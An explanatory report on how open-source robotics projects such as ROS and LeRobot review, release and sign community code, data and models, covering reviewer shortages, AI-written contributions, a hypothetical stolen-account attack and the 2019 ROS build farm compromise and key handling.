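# Trust in community contributions to open-source robotics: shared code, data and models

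## How contributions reach a robot, and what is taken on trust

Open-source robotics means building robots from software, recordings and trained models that anyone may download, use and change. Much of it is built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), whose current generation is ROS 2. Despite its name, ROS is a framework of libraries and conventions that lets one author's camera driver exchange messages with another author's motor controller. Programmers share ROS code as packages. *ROS package search for robot software development* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports a total of 7,570 packages in 2,644 repositories in August 2023.

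People also share a newer kind of contribution, the material robots learn from. A policy is a learned program that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. People often train one on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, usually while a person steers it. The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, a public website for datasets and models, and publishes LeRobot, a free library for recording demonstrations, training policies and running them on real robots. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot* documentation, the aim is that everyone can contribute and benefit.

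People who build on shared code, data and models mostly do not know the people who made them. In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi looked at 54 open-source ROS 2 projects on GitHub and found that 45 used packages from outside developers, often for central tasks such as planning.

### Three routes to a moving robot

Suppose a stranger fixes a bug in rclcpp, the library through which C++ programs use ROS 2. They open a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer (someone with the right to accept changes and release new versions) can accept or refuse. Under the ROS 2 core maintainer guide, opening the request triggers an automatic build and test of that one repository, on Linux only. A maintainer then starts a broader run by hand on Linux, macOS and Windows. The full set covers more than 300 packages and can take many hours, so maintainers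 usually pick a subset. At least one maintainer other than the author must read the change and approve it. The reviewer's checklist covers whether the change suits the package, works, follows the style rules and comes with tests and documentation, but not whether it is malicious.

After a fix is merged, a maintainer still has to release it before it reaches users' robots. The maintainer raises the version number and runs a tool called bloom, which prepares the release in a separate repository and opens another pull request, this one to rosdistro, the public list of packages in each ROS release. Once someone accepts that request, the build farm (the servers that turn source code into installable packages) compiles the code. Users then receive the compiled files in an update, rather than the source code the reviewer read.

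Demonstrations go through far fewer steps before publication. In the example in Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet* for LeRobot, a person steers one arm with another while two cameras film, and records 30 attempts at putting a red brick in a bowl. The right arrow key saves an attempt, the left arrow key deletes it, and Escape ends the session and uploads everything to the Hub under that person's account. So only the person steering judges the recordings before they are published. Anyone else can then name the dataset in a training command or stream it from the Hub, because Hugging Face uses one format for all LeRobot datasets.

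The third contribution is a checkpoint, a file holding a trained model's weights. A LeRobot user can give the training command the Hub name of somebody else's policy, train it further on new demonstrations (fine-tuning) and publish the result under a new name. Another user can then put that name into the command that runs a policy on a robot, which moves the arm indefinitely unless they set a duration. The code fix had to get through two rounds of tests and two pull requests, but the commands on the cheat sheet include no step where a second person examines the checkpoint.

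### Four assumptions

All three routes depend on things that people take as given:

1. The contributor is who they seem to be and means well.
2. Someone competent has read the contribution.
3. What the user receives is what the reviewer approved.
4. Data and model files are inert and honest: opening one starts no hidden program, and the recordings or weights do what their description promises.

Review is a person's judgement of what a contribution contains. Integrity means that a file has not changed since some earlier moment, such as when a server signed it. Provenance is a checkable record of who made a file, from what sources and by what process. None of these implies the others. For example, an unchanged file may already have been malicious when it was signed, and an accurate provenance record may lead back to source code that nobody has reviewed.

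*Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions*, from the security company Trail of Bits, gives a similar list for ordinary software. Developers assume that a package is the one they meant to install, that its real maintainers published it, that it matches the public source code, and that those maintainers will not turn malicious. The company notes that auditing a repository is pointless if the package came from code that is not in it. LeRobot users install Python packages, so they make all of these assumptions too. The Trail of Bits list has no counterpart to the assumption about data and model files, which is the one learned robotics relies on most.

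### Why projects extend this trust

The most important reason contributions are taken on trust is probably that there are too few people to review them. In *ROS News for the Week of December 2nd, 2025* (2025), Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, appealed for reviewers. It aims for two reviews of every pull request to its projects. A week later it said it was drowning in pull requests and invited anyone with a few spare hours to help, whether or not they were a maintainer. Many people who do this work are unpaid. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 open-source maintainers.

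Language models have made the review backlog worse. *Guidelines for AI-Assisted Contributions in the ROS Project*, from the committee that runs ROS (the ROS PMC), limits their use because unverified output shifts the work of checking from the author to the maintainer. A maintainer of Nav2, the ROS navigation software, replied that dozens of nonsensical AI-written "security" reports and rewrites had led to near burnout. False security reports are a particular nuisance because someone has to read them as carefully as real ones.

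Some packages have nobody actively reviewing contributions. In the forum thread *Abandoned joystick_drivers package*, a user noticed unanswered pull requests in a package that belongs to the standard ROS desktop installation. Its last two contributors had moved on to other jobs. A volunteer asked whether such a widely installed package needed a more controlled handover, and was told it would be easy because the organiser already knew the current maintainers and the volunteer's GitHub name. The argument in the thread was that one inexperienced maintainer is better than none, and nothing suggests that the decision was bad, but it relied on personal acquaintance in place of a check. The shortage of reviewers is also uneven. On 1 September 2026 the ROS PMC reported around 11 open requests in the rosdistro queue, which it considered good shape.

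When nobody has time to check a contribution, people rely on the contributor's record instead. According to ROS 2's *Contributing* page, maintainership is by invitation only, and candidates need a substantial number of code contributions and reviews within the last year. They receive write access after a short training. Such a record is decent evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of intentions, and people can keep their access after the reason for it has gone. At its meeting of 28 July 2026, the ROS PMC expected roughly 60 people to lose access to the core repositories, including holders of accounts left over from organisations no longer involved with ROS. Members also raised the idea of dropping human review for routine version updates from already authorised maintainers.

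ROS reviewers would probably deny that they judge contributions by the contributor's reputation. In a forum post, *PR evaluation Study*, Alami, Pardo Jimenez and Wasowski placed ROS firmly among the communities that judge the contribution and ignore who sent it. *Pull Request Governance In Open Source Communities*, by Alami, Pardo and colleagues, reports a survey of 387 contributors and maintainers in 15 communities. Among Linux kernel maintainers, 47% agreed that prior trust matters when they accept a change, against 7% in other communities, though the kernel analysis rests on only 19 respondents.

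That is what people report about themselves, and the written rules of ROS projects only partly match it. ros2_control, a framework for robot controllers, requires approval from two maintainers, or from one if the author is an active maintainer. *Handling Pull Requests*, from MoveIt, the main ROS project for arm motion, tells maintainers to merge if they see a "trustworthy" approval or the author is a colleague, provided that the author has dealt with all feedback. The large volume of AI-written code also pushes projects to consider who wrote a contribution. In July 2026 the ROS PMC saw a demonstration of a tool that sorts open pull requests into likely human, bot, likely AI and unknown, so that reviewers can look at the human ones first.

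Even strict security schemes ultimately depend on trusting someone. According to *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), SLSA, a security framework for open-source packages, reserves its highest rating for projects where two trusted people review every change. The paper also proposes contributor reputation as an extra signal for reviewers.

Openness is another reason for some confidence, because when anyone can inspect a contribution, someone may notice its faults. The ROS PMC says roughly 110 people ran a couple of thousand test cases on Lyrical, the 2026 ROS release. Yet one package still went out with a missing library after passing its tests, even though nobody had tried to hide the fault.

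Users rely on popularity in much the same way. According to Trail of Bits, they assume that maintainers of widely adopted packages will not suddenly add malicious code, so stars and download counts come to look like endorsements. But these counts measure use, and they don't help users judge the more than 2,000 ROS-related repositories that *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) found with fewer than five stars. Many users may not consider who wrote a package at all. Wang and colleagues read 100 requests for help finding a ROS package and extracted what mattered to the people asking. The criteria were the robot, the sensor, the package's type and function, and technical constraints such as a particular algorithm, but not who wrote the package.

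Much of this is a habit from the research labs where ROS began. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) recounts that ROS was first meant to give researchers tools for new work, and that its designers did not have security in mind. The habit extends beyond robotics. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) reports that nobody had yet systematically assessed the security of research software repositories. ROS also has problems of its own. *How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024) summarises earlier studies that blamed weak quality assurance in ROS on the project's mix of disciplines and the lack of a working plan for sustaining it.

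Projects are not negligent for trusting strangers' contributions. This trust gave the field its thousands of packages, and reusing them lets a small team assemble a working robot quickly and write only the new parts. Suspicion also has drawbacks. Kernel developers told Alami and colleagues about a social barrier that keeps beginners out, and the researchers advised ROS to mentor newcomers more. Most contributions are benign, and the maintainers who complained about AI-written pull requests described wasted time, not sabotage. But a process that makes it easy for honest strangers to contribute also makes it easy for malicious ones, and the risk falls on users who had no part in the decision to accept their work.

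### Who might abuse it

A malicious newcomer needs less than any other attacker, only an account and something to upload. *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (2021) found no security check on code submitted to the ROS platform, and the researchers tested this by publishing malicious packages of their own. A patient insider does honest work until the project gives them maintainer access, as the person behind the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor did over more than two years.

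An attacker can steal a contributor's account and exploit its owner's reputation instead of building one. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker used a stolen access token in October 2021 to publish versions of UAParser.js, a JavaScript library with millions of weekly downloads, that contained a cryptocurrency miner. Attackers can also publish a package under a name that resembles a trusted project's, which requires no access to the project itself. In 2022, somebody offered Rust programmers a malicious package called "rustdecimal" in place of the popular "rust_decimal". The same year, a variant of this attack affected PyTorch, the machine-learning library that the robotics project LeRobot uses. An attacker published a package with the same name as an internal PyTorch component. Installation tools gave the public copy priority, and PyTorch's nightly versions carried malware for five days.

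Finally, an intruder in the infrastructure can change software after reviewers have finished reading it. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted their code during compilation, so even a perfect review of the source code would not have caught it. SolarWinds then signed the compiled software and sent it to customers as a normal update.

Most flaws in robot software are honest mistakes, which become dangerous if an outsider finds and exploits them. A planted flaw can be the same line of code, so reviewers struggle to tell the two apart, and "I made a mistake" is a good excuse because it is usually true. Common defences are weaker against planted flaws. Dependency scanners look for vulnerabilities that somebody has already reported, so they do little against a new one that its author is keeping quiet about. Ordinary tests catch some accidental flaws, but a person planting one can read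 the public tests first and write code that passes them. Machine-written code makes review harder still. Autoware's *AI contribution policy*, from an open-source self-driving project, warns that such code looks plausible even when it is wrong, and requires authors to disclose it so that reviewers can adjust their scrutiny.

### What is different about robots

A compromised web library typically causes people to lose data or money, but a compromised robot can also hit someone, and an operator cannot undo a collision by restoring a backup. Xia and colleagues point out that ROS 2 commonly runs in settings such as autonomous driving, where the machine physically interacts with people.

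Contributions are also harder to review when maintainers lack the hardware. In the joystick thread, one would-be maintainer asked how to handle changes for devices that the maintainers do not own, and another developer admitted that maintaining a laser-scanner driver had been easy to justify only while the lab had scanners. A build server can confirm that such a driver compiles, but the reviewer may have to trust the contributor that it reads the device correctly.

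Robots also stay in service for years, often after support for their software has ended. Open Robotics set 31 May 2025 as the end of support for Noetic, the last release of the original ROS. When Xia and colleagues wrote, many projects had still not moved to ROS 2, and some ran both generations through a software bridge, although the original ROS has no security mechanisms of its own. A bad contribution that reached such a robot may stay there.

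A trained policy is harder to review than a C++ driver, which a reviewer can read line by line, however tedious that is. The policy's checkpoint is a very long list of numbers, and reading them gives no idea of what the arm will do. The practical alternative is to run the policy and watch. If the arm puts a brick in a bowl in thirty out of thirty trials, that is good evidence that the policy works with those bricks and bowls on that particular table, but very little evidence of how the arm will behave around an object the tester didn't think to include.

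## The ROS package index: what reviewers check and what they do not

Whether anyone reads a C++ driver before it reaches users is mostly up to its maintainers. The ROS package index's maintainers also review submissions, but they mainly check administrative details.

The ROS package index is rosdistro, a GitHub repository containing the lists that define each ROS distribution (a release such as Jazzy or Lyrical). For each package, rosdistro gives the code's address and the version to build, but not the code. A reviewer looking at a pull request sees a few lines of addresses and version numbers, and has to go elsewhere to read the code.

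### From source code to an update

Suppose a university lab has written a driver for a new depth camera and wants to offer it to Lyrical users. According to ROS's *Index Your Packages*, the lab must put the code in a public repository under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). It also adds the licence's standard short name to package.xml, the file that describes the package, and chooses a package name that follows the ROS naming rules. The lab then opens a pull request to add an entry to rosdistro with the code's address, the branch and a self-reported status such as "maintained". A reviewer looks at the request within a few days. After the merge, the driver appears on the public ROS Index website, but users can't yet install it from the ROS servers.

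ROS's *First Time Release* describes a second set of steps, which makes the package installable. A lab member joins a release team and gets a separate release repository in the ros2-gbp GitHub organisation. They then run a command that raises the version number, tags that version of the code and pushes both changes to the lab's own repository. Bloom then fills the release repository and opens the pull request to rosdistro.

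A rosdistro maintainer usually merges this request in a day or two. The build farm compiles the driver, and if that works, the package appears 24 to 48 hours later in ros-testing, a repository for people who want to try packages early. Every two to four weeks, the distribution's release manager copies the contents of ros-testing into the main repository. ROS developers call this a sync, and it delivers the driver to ordinary users with the build farm's signature.

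Later versions take much less work to release. The team and the release repository already exist, so a single bloom command is enough, as ROS's *Core maintainer guide* shows for rclcpp.

The build farm compiles what is in the release repository, which can differ from what the lab published. Bloom's settings include a directory for patches. In July 2026 the ROS PMC discussed packagers' old practice of adding a package.xml at this stage to software that lacks one. Members no longer recommend it, but it still works. Packagers have good reasons for such changes, since many useful libraries come from people who have never heard of ROS.

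According to ROS's *New Packages for Jazzy Jalisco 2026-11-16* (2026), one sync brought Jazzy users 44 new packages and 724 updates. Fewer separate decisions were involved, because one project often releases many packages at once (19 of the 44 new ones have names beginning with "easynav"). Even so, no release manager could read that much changed code, and the job doesn't require it. Release managers look for regressions, mostly packages that used to build and no longer do. The ROS PMC recorded that a sync of the Kilted distribution on 21 August 2026 covered 471 packages with no regressions. This was a good sign that the packages still worked together, but it gave no information about whether any of them was malicious.

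### What the guidelines cover

The review guidelines in the rosdistro repository treat new packages, new versions of existing packages, and entries for outside software differently.

Under the 2024 text, reviewers must check a new package's licence, public source, metadata and name. ROS's current instructions to packagers list the same requirements, so they seem not to have changed much. None of these requirements concerns what the code does. The lab's camera driver could meet all four and still send a copy of every image to a stranger's server.

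Even the licence check has missed some packages. In August 2026 the ROS PMC discussed a position taken by the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF), the foundation behind ROS, that the build farm should not distribute material without an OSI-approved licence. Several packages already in the index did not meet this requirement, including the driver for Universal Robots' industrial arms. The committee planned to remove them and to check each package's declared licence automatically.

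Checking for undeclared licences is harder, and the committee's reasons apply equally to malicious code. Nobody re-checks a package after reviewers accept it. Some packages also fetch another project's code while the build farm is compiling them, and the committee acknowledged in its minutes that this makes inspection impossible. Reviewers therefore can't see that code's licence or any backdoor in it. One member suggested scanning every file for copyright notices, which would be easy to automate, but detecting malicious code is much harder. The committee settled on a best-effort approach and noted that community members had reported licence problems before.

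New versions of existing packages get the least attention. Under the 2024 guidelines, a reviewer can merge a version update without further review unless the distribution is in a freeze, the period before a sync when the release manager holds changes back. *First Time Release* tells maintainers that someone will review and merge their request, which is consistent with the guidelines if the review only checks that the request is in order. Such light review is strange because most packages that reach users are updates. In the November Jazzy sync, updates outnumbered new packages by about sixteen to one.

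Reviewers check entries for outside software most closely. ROS packages often need ordinary libraries from Ubuntu or another operating system, and a tool called rosdep looks up what each system calls them. According to an older copy of the contribution guide, every change to these lookup rules requires two people, one to approve it and another to merge it. Submitters should link to the library's page on Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora or the Python package site and say what they need it for. In August 2026, the queue still contained requests waiting for a second approval.

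A line in a lookup table needs two reviewers, while a new version of a motor controller needs one, who may not read its code. The difference makes some sense, because a wrong entry could send everyone who needs a library to the wrong package, and a reviewer can check the entry in a minute by following the link. Reviewing a motor controller could take days and might require having the motor to test it on.

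Part of the checking is automatic. At ROSCon 2024, the ROS developers' conference, a build-farm maintainer presented rosdistro-reviewer, a program that comments on a pull request shortly after someone opens or changes it. The sample output in cottsay's *New automation for validating rosdistro changes* covers whether new rosdep names follow the rules, whether rosdep supports the listed operating systems, and whether the file is formatted correctly, including whether there are enough spaces before a comment. The program gives submitters faster answers and saves reviewers some tedium, but these checks cover only the index's own files, not the packages they point to.

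### Who may release, and for how long

People get permission to release a package through a release team, which is a list of GitHub users and the release repositories they can change. nuclearsandwich explained this arrangement in *Ros2-gbp release repository permissions are now managed via GitHub repository*, when ROS was moving its Rolling distribution to Ubuntu Jammy. One person can belong to several teams, and several teams can share a repository. The lists are public, which is a strength because anyone can look up who can release a given package. People request changes to the lists by filing an issue or a pull request.

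nuclearsandwich filled most of the first teams with people who had contributed to each release repository in the past. That was sensible, since somebody had to be on the lists and these people had done the work. But it turned a record of past help into a standing permission, and the announcement sets no date on which anyone has to renew it.

The credentials can last just as long. *First Time Release* advises maintainers to create a GitHub access token so they don't have to keep typing a password. It tells them to choose "No expiration" and save the token in a file on their computer. Maintainers who use two-factor authentication need such a token anyway. Anyone who copies the file can act as the maintainer until somebody revokes the token, which could take years if the theft goes unnoticed.

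In July 2026 the ROS PMC discussed a plan to take access away from roughly 60 people, but it would deal with only some of this. The plan covers people in the GitHub organisations ros2 and ament who can change code or start test runs without being committers, the project's term for contributors with formal write access. The committee would invite active people to become committers and remove accounts with no commits for about a year. One member asked that everyone affected get a warning first, so the change would not seem unilateral, and the committee lead agreed. The plan does not mention ros2-gbp, which holds the release repositories, so a camera driver's release team could remain unchanged even if the committee carried out the plan in full.

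On 18 August, the ROS PMC (2026) compared who was contributing with who held committer status and proposed four new committers. It said that newcomers should start with access to a defined set of repositories instead of broad access, and two weeks later it postponed the ballot until each candidate had such a set. This limits what a thief could reach with one stolen account, but only for people who join from now on.

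Removing people has been harder than adding them. Over the summer the committee voted to give emeritus status to two of its members who had stepped back. According to the ROS PMC (2026), the votes were invalid because the project's charter contains no way to remove a committee member. The charter doesn't cover resignation either. The committee called this an oversight, and nothing suggests that either member posed a risk. To fix it, a higher body must change the charter, and then another vote must be held.

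Companies also stop maintaining packages. The Japanese self-driving company TIER IV maintained the osqp_vendor package, which supplies a mathematical solver that MoveIt needs in the newest distributions. The company had effectively abandoned the package and took several months to reply. In July the committee agreed to let the MoveIt project maintain its own copy. A known project with an obvious need for the package is close to an ideal new owner, but the committee had to decide this case by case.

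### Taking people out of the process

Because there are so few reviewers, the ROS PMC has been looking for steps to automate. It has gone furthest with Rolling, the continuously updated distribution from which each new release starts. On 4 August 2026 the committee approved automatic syncs for Rolling. For each type of processor, the build farm will first build the packages in testing. The sync will then go ahead if the packages pass and include everything in desktop_full, a large standard installation, plus a set percentage of all packages.

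By 1 September the ROS PMC had set that percentage at 80%. This allows about 200 packages to drop out in one sync, which matches the most that Rolling's manager had ever removed by hand. On 8 September the automation still had to be tried on the test servers. Other distributions keep their manual syncs.

One member had asked colleagues to watch the results for the first few weeks to make sure the system was not "syncing garbage through". He meant broken software. The automation probably makes little difference to the risk from malicious software, because the person who did manual syncs also judged by which packages built and how many would disappear. It could shorten the time a bad release spends in testing, where someone might notice it. But Rolling had not been synced since it moved to a new version of Ubuntu, and its users were missing fixes.

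Dropping human approval for routine version updates, as suggested in July, would mostly end a formality, given what the guidelines already allow. A person merging these requests might still notice something odd, such as a release from a package that nobody had touched for three years, or a burst of releases from one account overnight. A script could flag those cases too, without the risk of fatigue. The argument for keeping a person would be stronger if reviewers had time to look, but two people share rosdistro duty each week, and on 8 September they had around 35 open requests.

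Members raised the idea while listing possible work for a future "rosdistro lead". The list also included a security officer. The committee's lead currently fills that role, which matters more now that the foundation has duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act.

The committee also has no written standard for what belongs in the index. On 1 September the ROS PMC discussed a submission that bundled copies of robot descriptions, the files that give a robot's shape and joints. Reviewers found the name too generic, and one asked whether the index should accept the package at all, since the copies would diverge from the originals. Another pointed out that the project has no content guideline or quality bar, so members argue each case from the beginning. The committee's lead agreed to draft one. A week later the submitter chose a more specific name and explained that the package provides realistic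 test data, and the committee agreed to merge it.

That careful discussion took up time at two meetings and was about the package's name and purpose, which are natural topics for a new package. Once a package is in the index, its next version can reach users without any comparable discussion. The content guideline, the removal of old access and the question of human approval were still open in early September, and the committee does not appear to have settled any of them by December 2026.

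### Rules for AI-written contributions

OSRF at first asked people not to use generative AI in submissions to its projects while a technical committee studied the risks. It then allowed such tools on the condition that contributors disclose their use of AI, verify the output and make sure that it doesn't violate copyright, as Biggs summarised in *OSRF Adopts Policy on Use of Generative AI in Contributions*.

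The ROS PMC has since added rules about behaviour. Contributors must understand every line they submit and be able to defend it themselves. Maintainers close a pull request without review if it relies on functions that do not exist, and they can block people who keep sending such requests. The details are not yet settled. In September, members discussed whether contributors should disclose AI use in the pull request's description or in the record of each change, and one member argued that knowing which model wrote what is useful in itself.

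These rules apply only to repositories that the foundation's governing alliance manages. Nav2 and companies that build on ROS set their own. So the rules cover the lines a contributor submits to rosdistro, but not necessarily the package those lines point to. A package written entirely by a language model can enter the index even if its owner has never read it, as long as it has a proper licence and an acceptable name.

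The rules also depend on people being honest about their tools. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. About one in five contributors never mention that they used AI. Where projects have no policy, maintainers check AI-assisted code by reading it or by trusting contributors they know, and about a quarter have no check. Across all projects, respondents estimated that about one in four incoming changes is low quality or AI-generated. The survey covers open source in general and reports impressions rather than counts, but the results fit what ROS maintainers describe.

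ROS maintainers now use Baffle Maker to help triage pull requests, sorting them by whether a human probably wrote them. According to the ROS PMC, the tool collects information about each contributor, marks project members and flags undisclosed AI use. Maintainers liked it, and at one meeting in late July they spent far less time discussing how AI writes and more time assigning work. At the time, the tool ran from one developer's personal web page. A few weeks later it failed to update before a meeting, so the group sorted through stale items.

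All of this protects reviewers' time, which matters because tired reviewers miss things, but it does little to stop an attacker. An attacker can explain every line of a malicious change, probably better than an honest beginner can explain a clumsy one. If reviewers first review contributions that seem to come from humans, an attacker with a convincing account also gets their attention early and looks like the kind of contributor they want.

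### The comparison with a Linux distribution

During the argument about the robot descriptions, a committee member called rosdistro a curated set, more like a Linux distribution than an index where anyone can upload. If so, users could reasonably trust it more than a public package site. But according to the committee's minutes on licences from a week earlier, ROS accepts packaging from the whole world and does not curate a fixed set.

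Debian, the volunteer-run distribution on which Ubuntu is based, checks the identity and packaging knowledge of people who apply to upload freely. Its servers accept only uploads signed by someone with upload rights. Debian's members also treat these rights as a matter for the whole project, and Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists past votes on package upload rules in 2007 and membership procedures in 2008. The ROS release guides, by comparison, call for a GitHub account and a place on a release team.

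Like ROS, Debian does not have a second person read every update. Once it has admitted a developer, that developer can generally upload a new version of a package without anyone else looking at the code. Both projects rely on the packager for updates, but Debian has better reason to, mainly because it finds out more about people before giving them that freedom. rosdistro resembles a Linux distribution in how it handles names, licences and duplicates, and this curation saves users a lot of trouble, but it is not a security check.

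Debian and ROS have ended up with closer policies on AI. One proposal before Debian's members in July 2026 would have banned all contributions written with the help of a language model. According to the ROS PMC, the outcome of the vote was similar to ROS's existing policy.

### If someone steals a maintainer's account

An attacker could steal the GitHub credentials of a maintainer whom everyone in the project trusts and whose gripper driver has been in Jazzy for two years. The attacker could then release version 2.3.5 of the driver with a few malicious lines of code.

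The thief might first fail at the driver's own repository. Some projects accept changes only through pull requests, and a colleague who has to approve one might ask questions. A driver with only one maintainer usually has no such colleague. The version number raises no suspicion, because ROS allows small updates within a distribution and discourages only those that break compatibility, and the person making the release decides which kind an update is.

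Suppose an account on a package's release team submits a new version containing hostile code. The release repository accepts it because the account is on the team. At rosdistro, the automatic checks pass because the file is correctly formatted. The reviewer on duty sees the version number change from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5, in a request from the account that always sends them, and merges it. During a freeze the request would wait, but only to keep the distribution stable. The build farm would stop the release if the hostile code did not compile.

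The best chance to catch the hostile code is probably while the driver is in ros-testing. Someone may install the new driver on a real gripper and notice odd behavior, but it's possible that no one will test this driver or that the hostile code will have no visible effect. The real maintainer may also notice a release they never made. If neither happens, the release manager finds no regressions, and the driver goes out to Jazzy users along with several hundred other packages.

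No one is responsible for checking whether the maintainer really sent the release or what its code does. Dropping human approval would barely change the outcome, since the reviewer in this example approved a version number. Two other changes might help more. If tokens expired after a few months, a thief would have less time to use a stolen one. If a second member of the release team had to confirm each release, a thief with one account couldn't publish one alone. But this would also slow down every legitimate release, and it wouldn't help packages whose release team is one person.

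## What a signed package proves: the 2019 ROS compromise and a later experiment

In the gripper example, the hostile driver reaches Jazzy users with a valid signature from the build farm. The signature correctly shows that the package came from the build farm and that nobody has changed it since.

### What the installer checks

A publisher signs files with a secret number, the signing key. Anyone can use the matching number, the public key, to confirm that the holder of the signing key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. Someone who installs ROS on Ubuntu adds the ROS public key to their computer, and Ubuntu's package installer, APT, uses it to check later updates.

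APT verifies packages through a single signed file, called Release, rather than a signature on each package. According to the APT manual, the server computes a checksum for every package, a short code that changes if the package changes, and lists these checksums in an index. It then puts the checksums of the index files into Release and signs it. The user's computer checks the signature on Release, then the index against Release, then the gripper driver against the index. If anyone has altered one byte of the driver since the server signed Release, the last check fails.

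This design protects users if someone on the network swaps a package during the download, or breaks into a mirror (a server that holds copies of the packages) and changes the copies. Both attacks are realistic for ROS users. The *ROS signing key migration guide* was published by the Infrastructure PMC, the committee that looks after ROS's servers. In the discussion under it in May 2025, the guide's author said that packages.ros.org did not offer encrypted connections because of its hosting setup. A user in the same discussion described installing ROS from a mirror at a Dutch university. For that user, the signature was the main protection a package had on its way to the robot.

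The manual also lists what the check doesn't cover. Trusting an archive means trusting whoever runs it, but the packages may still contain malicious code. The check gives no protection if an intruder controls the signing server or has the signing key. It also depends on the user having the right public key.

### An intruder on the build farm

At the end of May 2019, ROS users learned that someone had broken into the machine that built packages for the original ROS. According to gerkey's *Security issue on ROS build farm*, the intruder probably got in through a flaw in a plugin for Jenkins, the program that runs the farm's builds. The intruder gained enough control of the machine to read the signing key and to put packages into the public repository. APT's signature check cannot protect users if an intruder does either.

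The team worked with outside security experts and had no evidence that the intruder had done either of these things. It reported no sign of anything beyond an ordinary attack by a group that wanted free computing time. That is plausible, because build servers are powerful and people who break in to use their processors have little reason to care about robots. But the team also said it would probably never be able to rule out interference with the packages completely. An intruder with that much control can often delete the traces, so a lack of evidence is only weak reassurance. Checking the signatures wouldn't help either, because a package signed by the intruder would look exactly like one signed by the build farm.

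The team therefore patched the plugin flaw and set up a new farm with a new signing key. It recompiled every Ubuntu package for Kinetic, Lunar, Melodic and Indigo, although support for Indigo had already ended. The whole response took about a week and a half, including nights and a weekend, and engineers from Amazon's cloud division helped.

Rebuilding removes anything an intruder added to the compiled packages, as long as the source code is clean, but it doesn't reveal whether an intruder added anything. To find out, the team would have needed reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces identical files, so that any difference between an old package and its replacement is suspicious. Rebuilding also can't clean a robot that has already run a tampered package, since the malicious code may have copied itself elsewhere on the machine.

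The team didn't rebuild the other out-of-support distributions. It moved their packages to a separate server, snapshots.ros.org, and re-signed the package lists with that server's own key, which had always been different from the exposed one. The team told users to make their own risk assessments. This was a reasonable decision for a small team with more urgent work, but it put packages that an intruder might have altered before the move under a valid signature from a key that nobody had reason to doubt. The signature proved only that the files had not changed since the move.

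ROS 2 had its own build farm, but both farms signed with the same key. An attacker who copied the key could have signed fake ROS 2 packages too. In the announcement *Key rotation for ROS 2 apt repositories*, the team said it believed the ROS 2 repositories were intact, so it left the packages unchanged and only retired the key. This makes sense if only the key was exposed, because an attacker would still have needed a way to get fake packages to users, such as through a mirror. Even so, a break-in at one farm forced users of both to change keys, which separate keys would have avoided.

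By 7 June the new key was in place, and tfoote (2019) asked everyone who installed packages from the main ROS server to add it and delete the old one by hand. People who had written the old key into their own container recipes or automated test scripts had to change those too. Users needed the new key to get further updates, but they could easily forget to delete the old one. The team pointed out that leaving the old key in place would not break anything but would leave the computer open to misuse of the key. If the intruder did copy it, a robot whose owner hadn't deleted the old key might still accept packages signed with it.

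The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body, lists the case in its catalogue of supply-chain compromises. CNCF's *Security issue on ROS build farm* classifies it as a combined attack on signing, publishing infrastructure and developer tools. This classification describes what the intruder could reach, but the ROS team had not found any tampered packages.

### Replacing the key

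The team had made the 2019 key in a hurry, and its public half had a default expiry date two years away. According to *Post-mortem* (Scott and nuclearsandwich, 2021), somebody noticed the date and the team planned to review how it handled keys but never did. Open Robotics' *ROS GPG Key Expiration Incident* adds that nobody had set a reminder. The key expired on 29 May 2021, when it was still Friday evening in the United States, at the start of a long weekend. APT began rejecting updates from the ROS servers. Nobody had broken in this time, and the packages were unaffected.

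To restore service, the team extended the signing key's expiry date to 1 June 2025 and republished the public key. It considered making a new signing key but decided to change as little as possible. Users had to fetch the public key again either way, but keeping the same signing key left its fingerprint, the short identifier people use to look it up, unchanged, so existing instructions remained correct. The drawback is that a later expiry date gives a thief more time to use the key if it is stolen.

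Scott and nuclearsandwich announced four changes that the team would make as it prepared for the next release:

1. Deliver public keys in ordinary packages, so that computers receive new ones along with their other updates.
2. Create a root key, keep it somewhere physically secure, and use it to generate separate subkeys for the build farm and other services. If an intruder stole a subkey, the team could replace it and keep the root.
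3. Replace the subkeys on a schedule.
4. Revise the internal procedures for handling incidents.

Two years later most of this had stalled. In 2023 the key for the snapshots server also expired, because the team had not checked that server when it fixed the main key. In the forum thread *Again... Snapshot repo GPG key expired*, a user asked what had happened to the promised measures. A member of the infrastructure team replied that the signing keys were in many ways the most important individual assets the foundation managed. But almost any change to them required every user to update their own system by hand, so the team had tried to plan one "perfect" migration and had ended up in "a bit of paralysis". The team had also found, when it tried to use hardware-backed keys and subkeys, that it did not fully understand them. The member saw a new reason to finish the work, because the people running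 the servers no longer had to be employees or contractors of the foundation.

The team delivered the first change in May 2025, shortly before the main key was due to expire again. The Infrastructure PMC released packages that install the public key together with the repository settings. In its guide, the committee described them as the first step towards replacing keys without breaking users' systems. It seems to have extended the 2019 key again instead of replacing it, because Hugal31 wrote in *ROS Signing key expiracy* that the new package contained the key with an updated expiry date. The snapshots key had the same fingerprint in 2025 as in 2023, so the team must have extended that one too.

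The guide mentions no root key, subkeys or replacement schedule, and ROS does not appear to have adopted any of them as of December 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the internal procedures have improved. A shortage of people probably explains some of the delay. In July 2026, the ROS PMC noted that nobody had stood for ROS project leader, which used to be a full-time paid job.

The missing parts matter most after a key is stolen. When a package delivers a new key, the user's computer accepts the package because it is signed with the old key. That works for a planned replacement, but after an intrusion like the one in 2019, a thief with the old key could also sign a fake key update, and users' computers couldn't distinguish it from the real one. With a secure root key, the team could sign the replacement with a key the thief didn't have.

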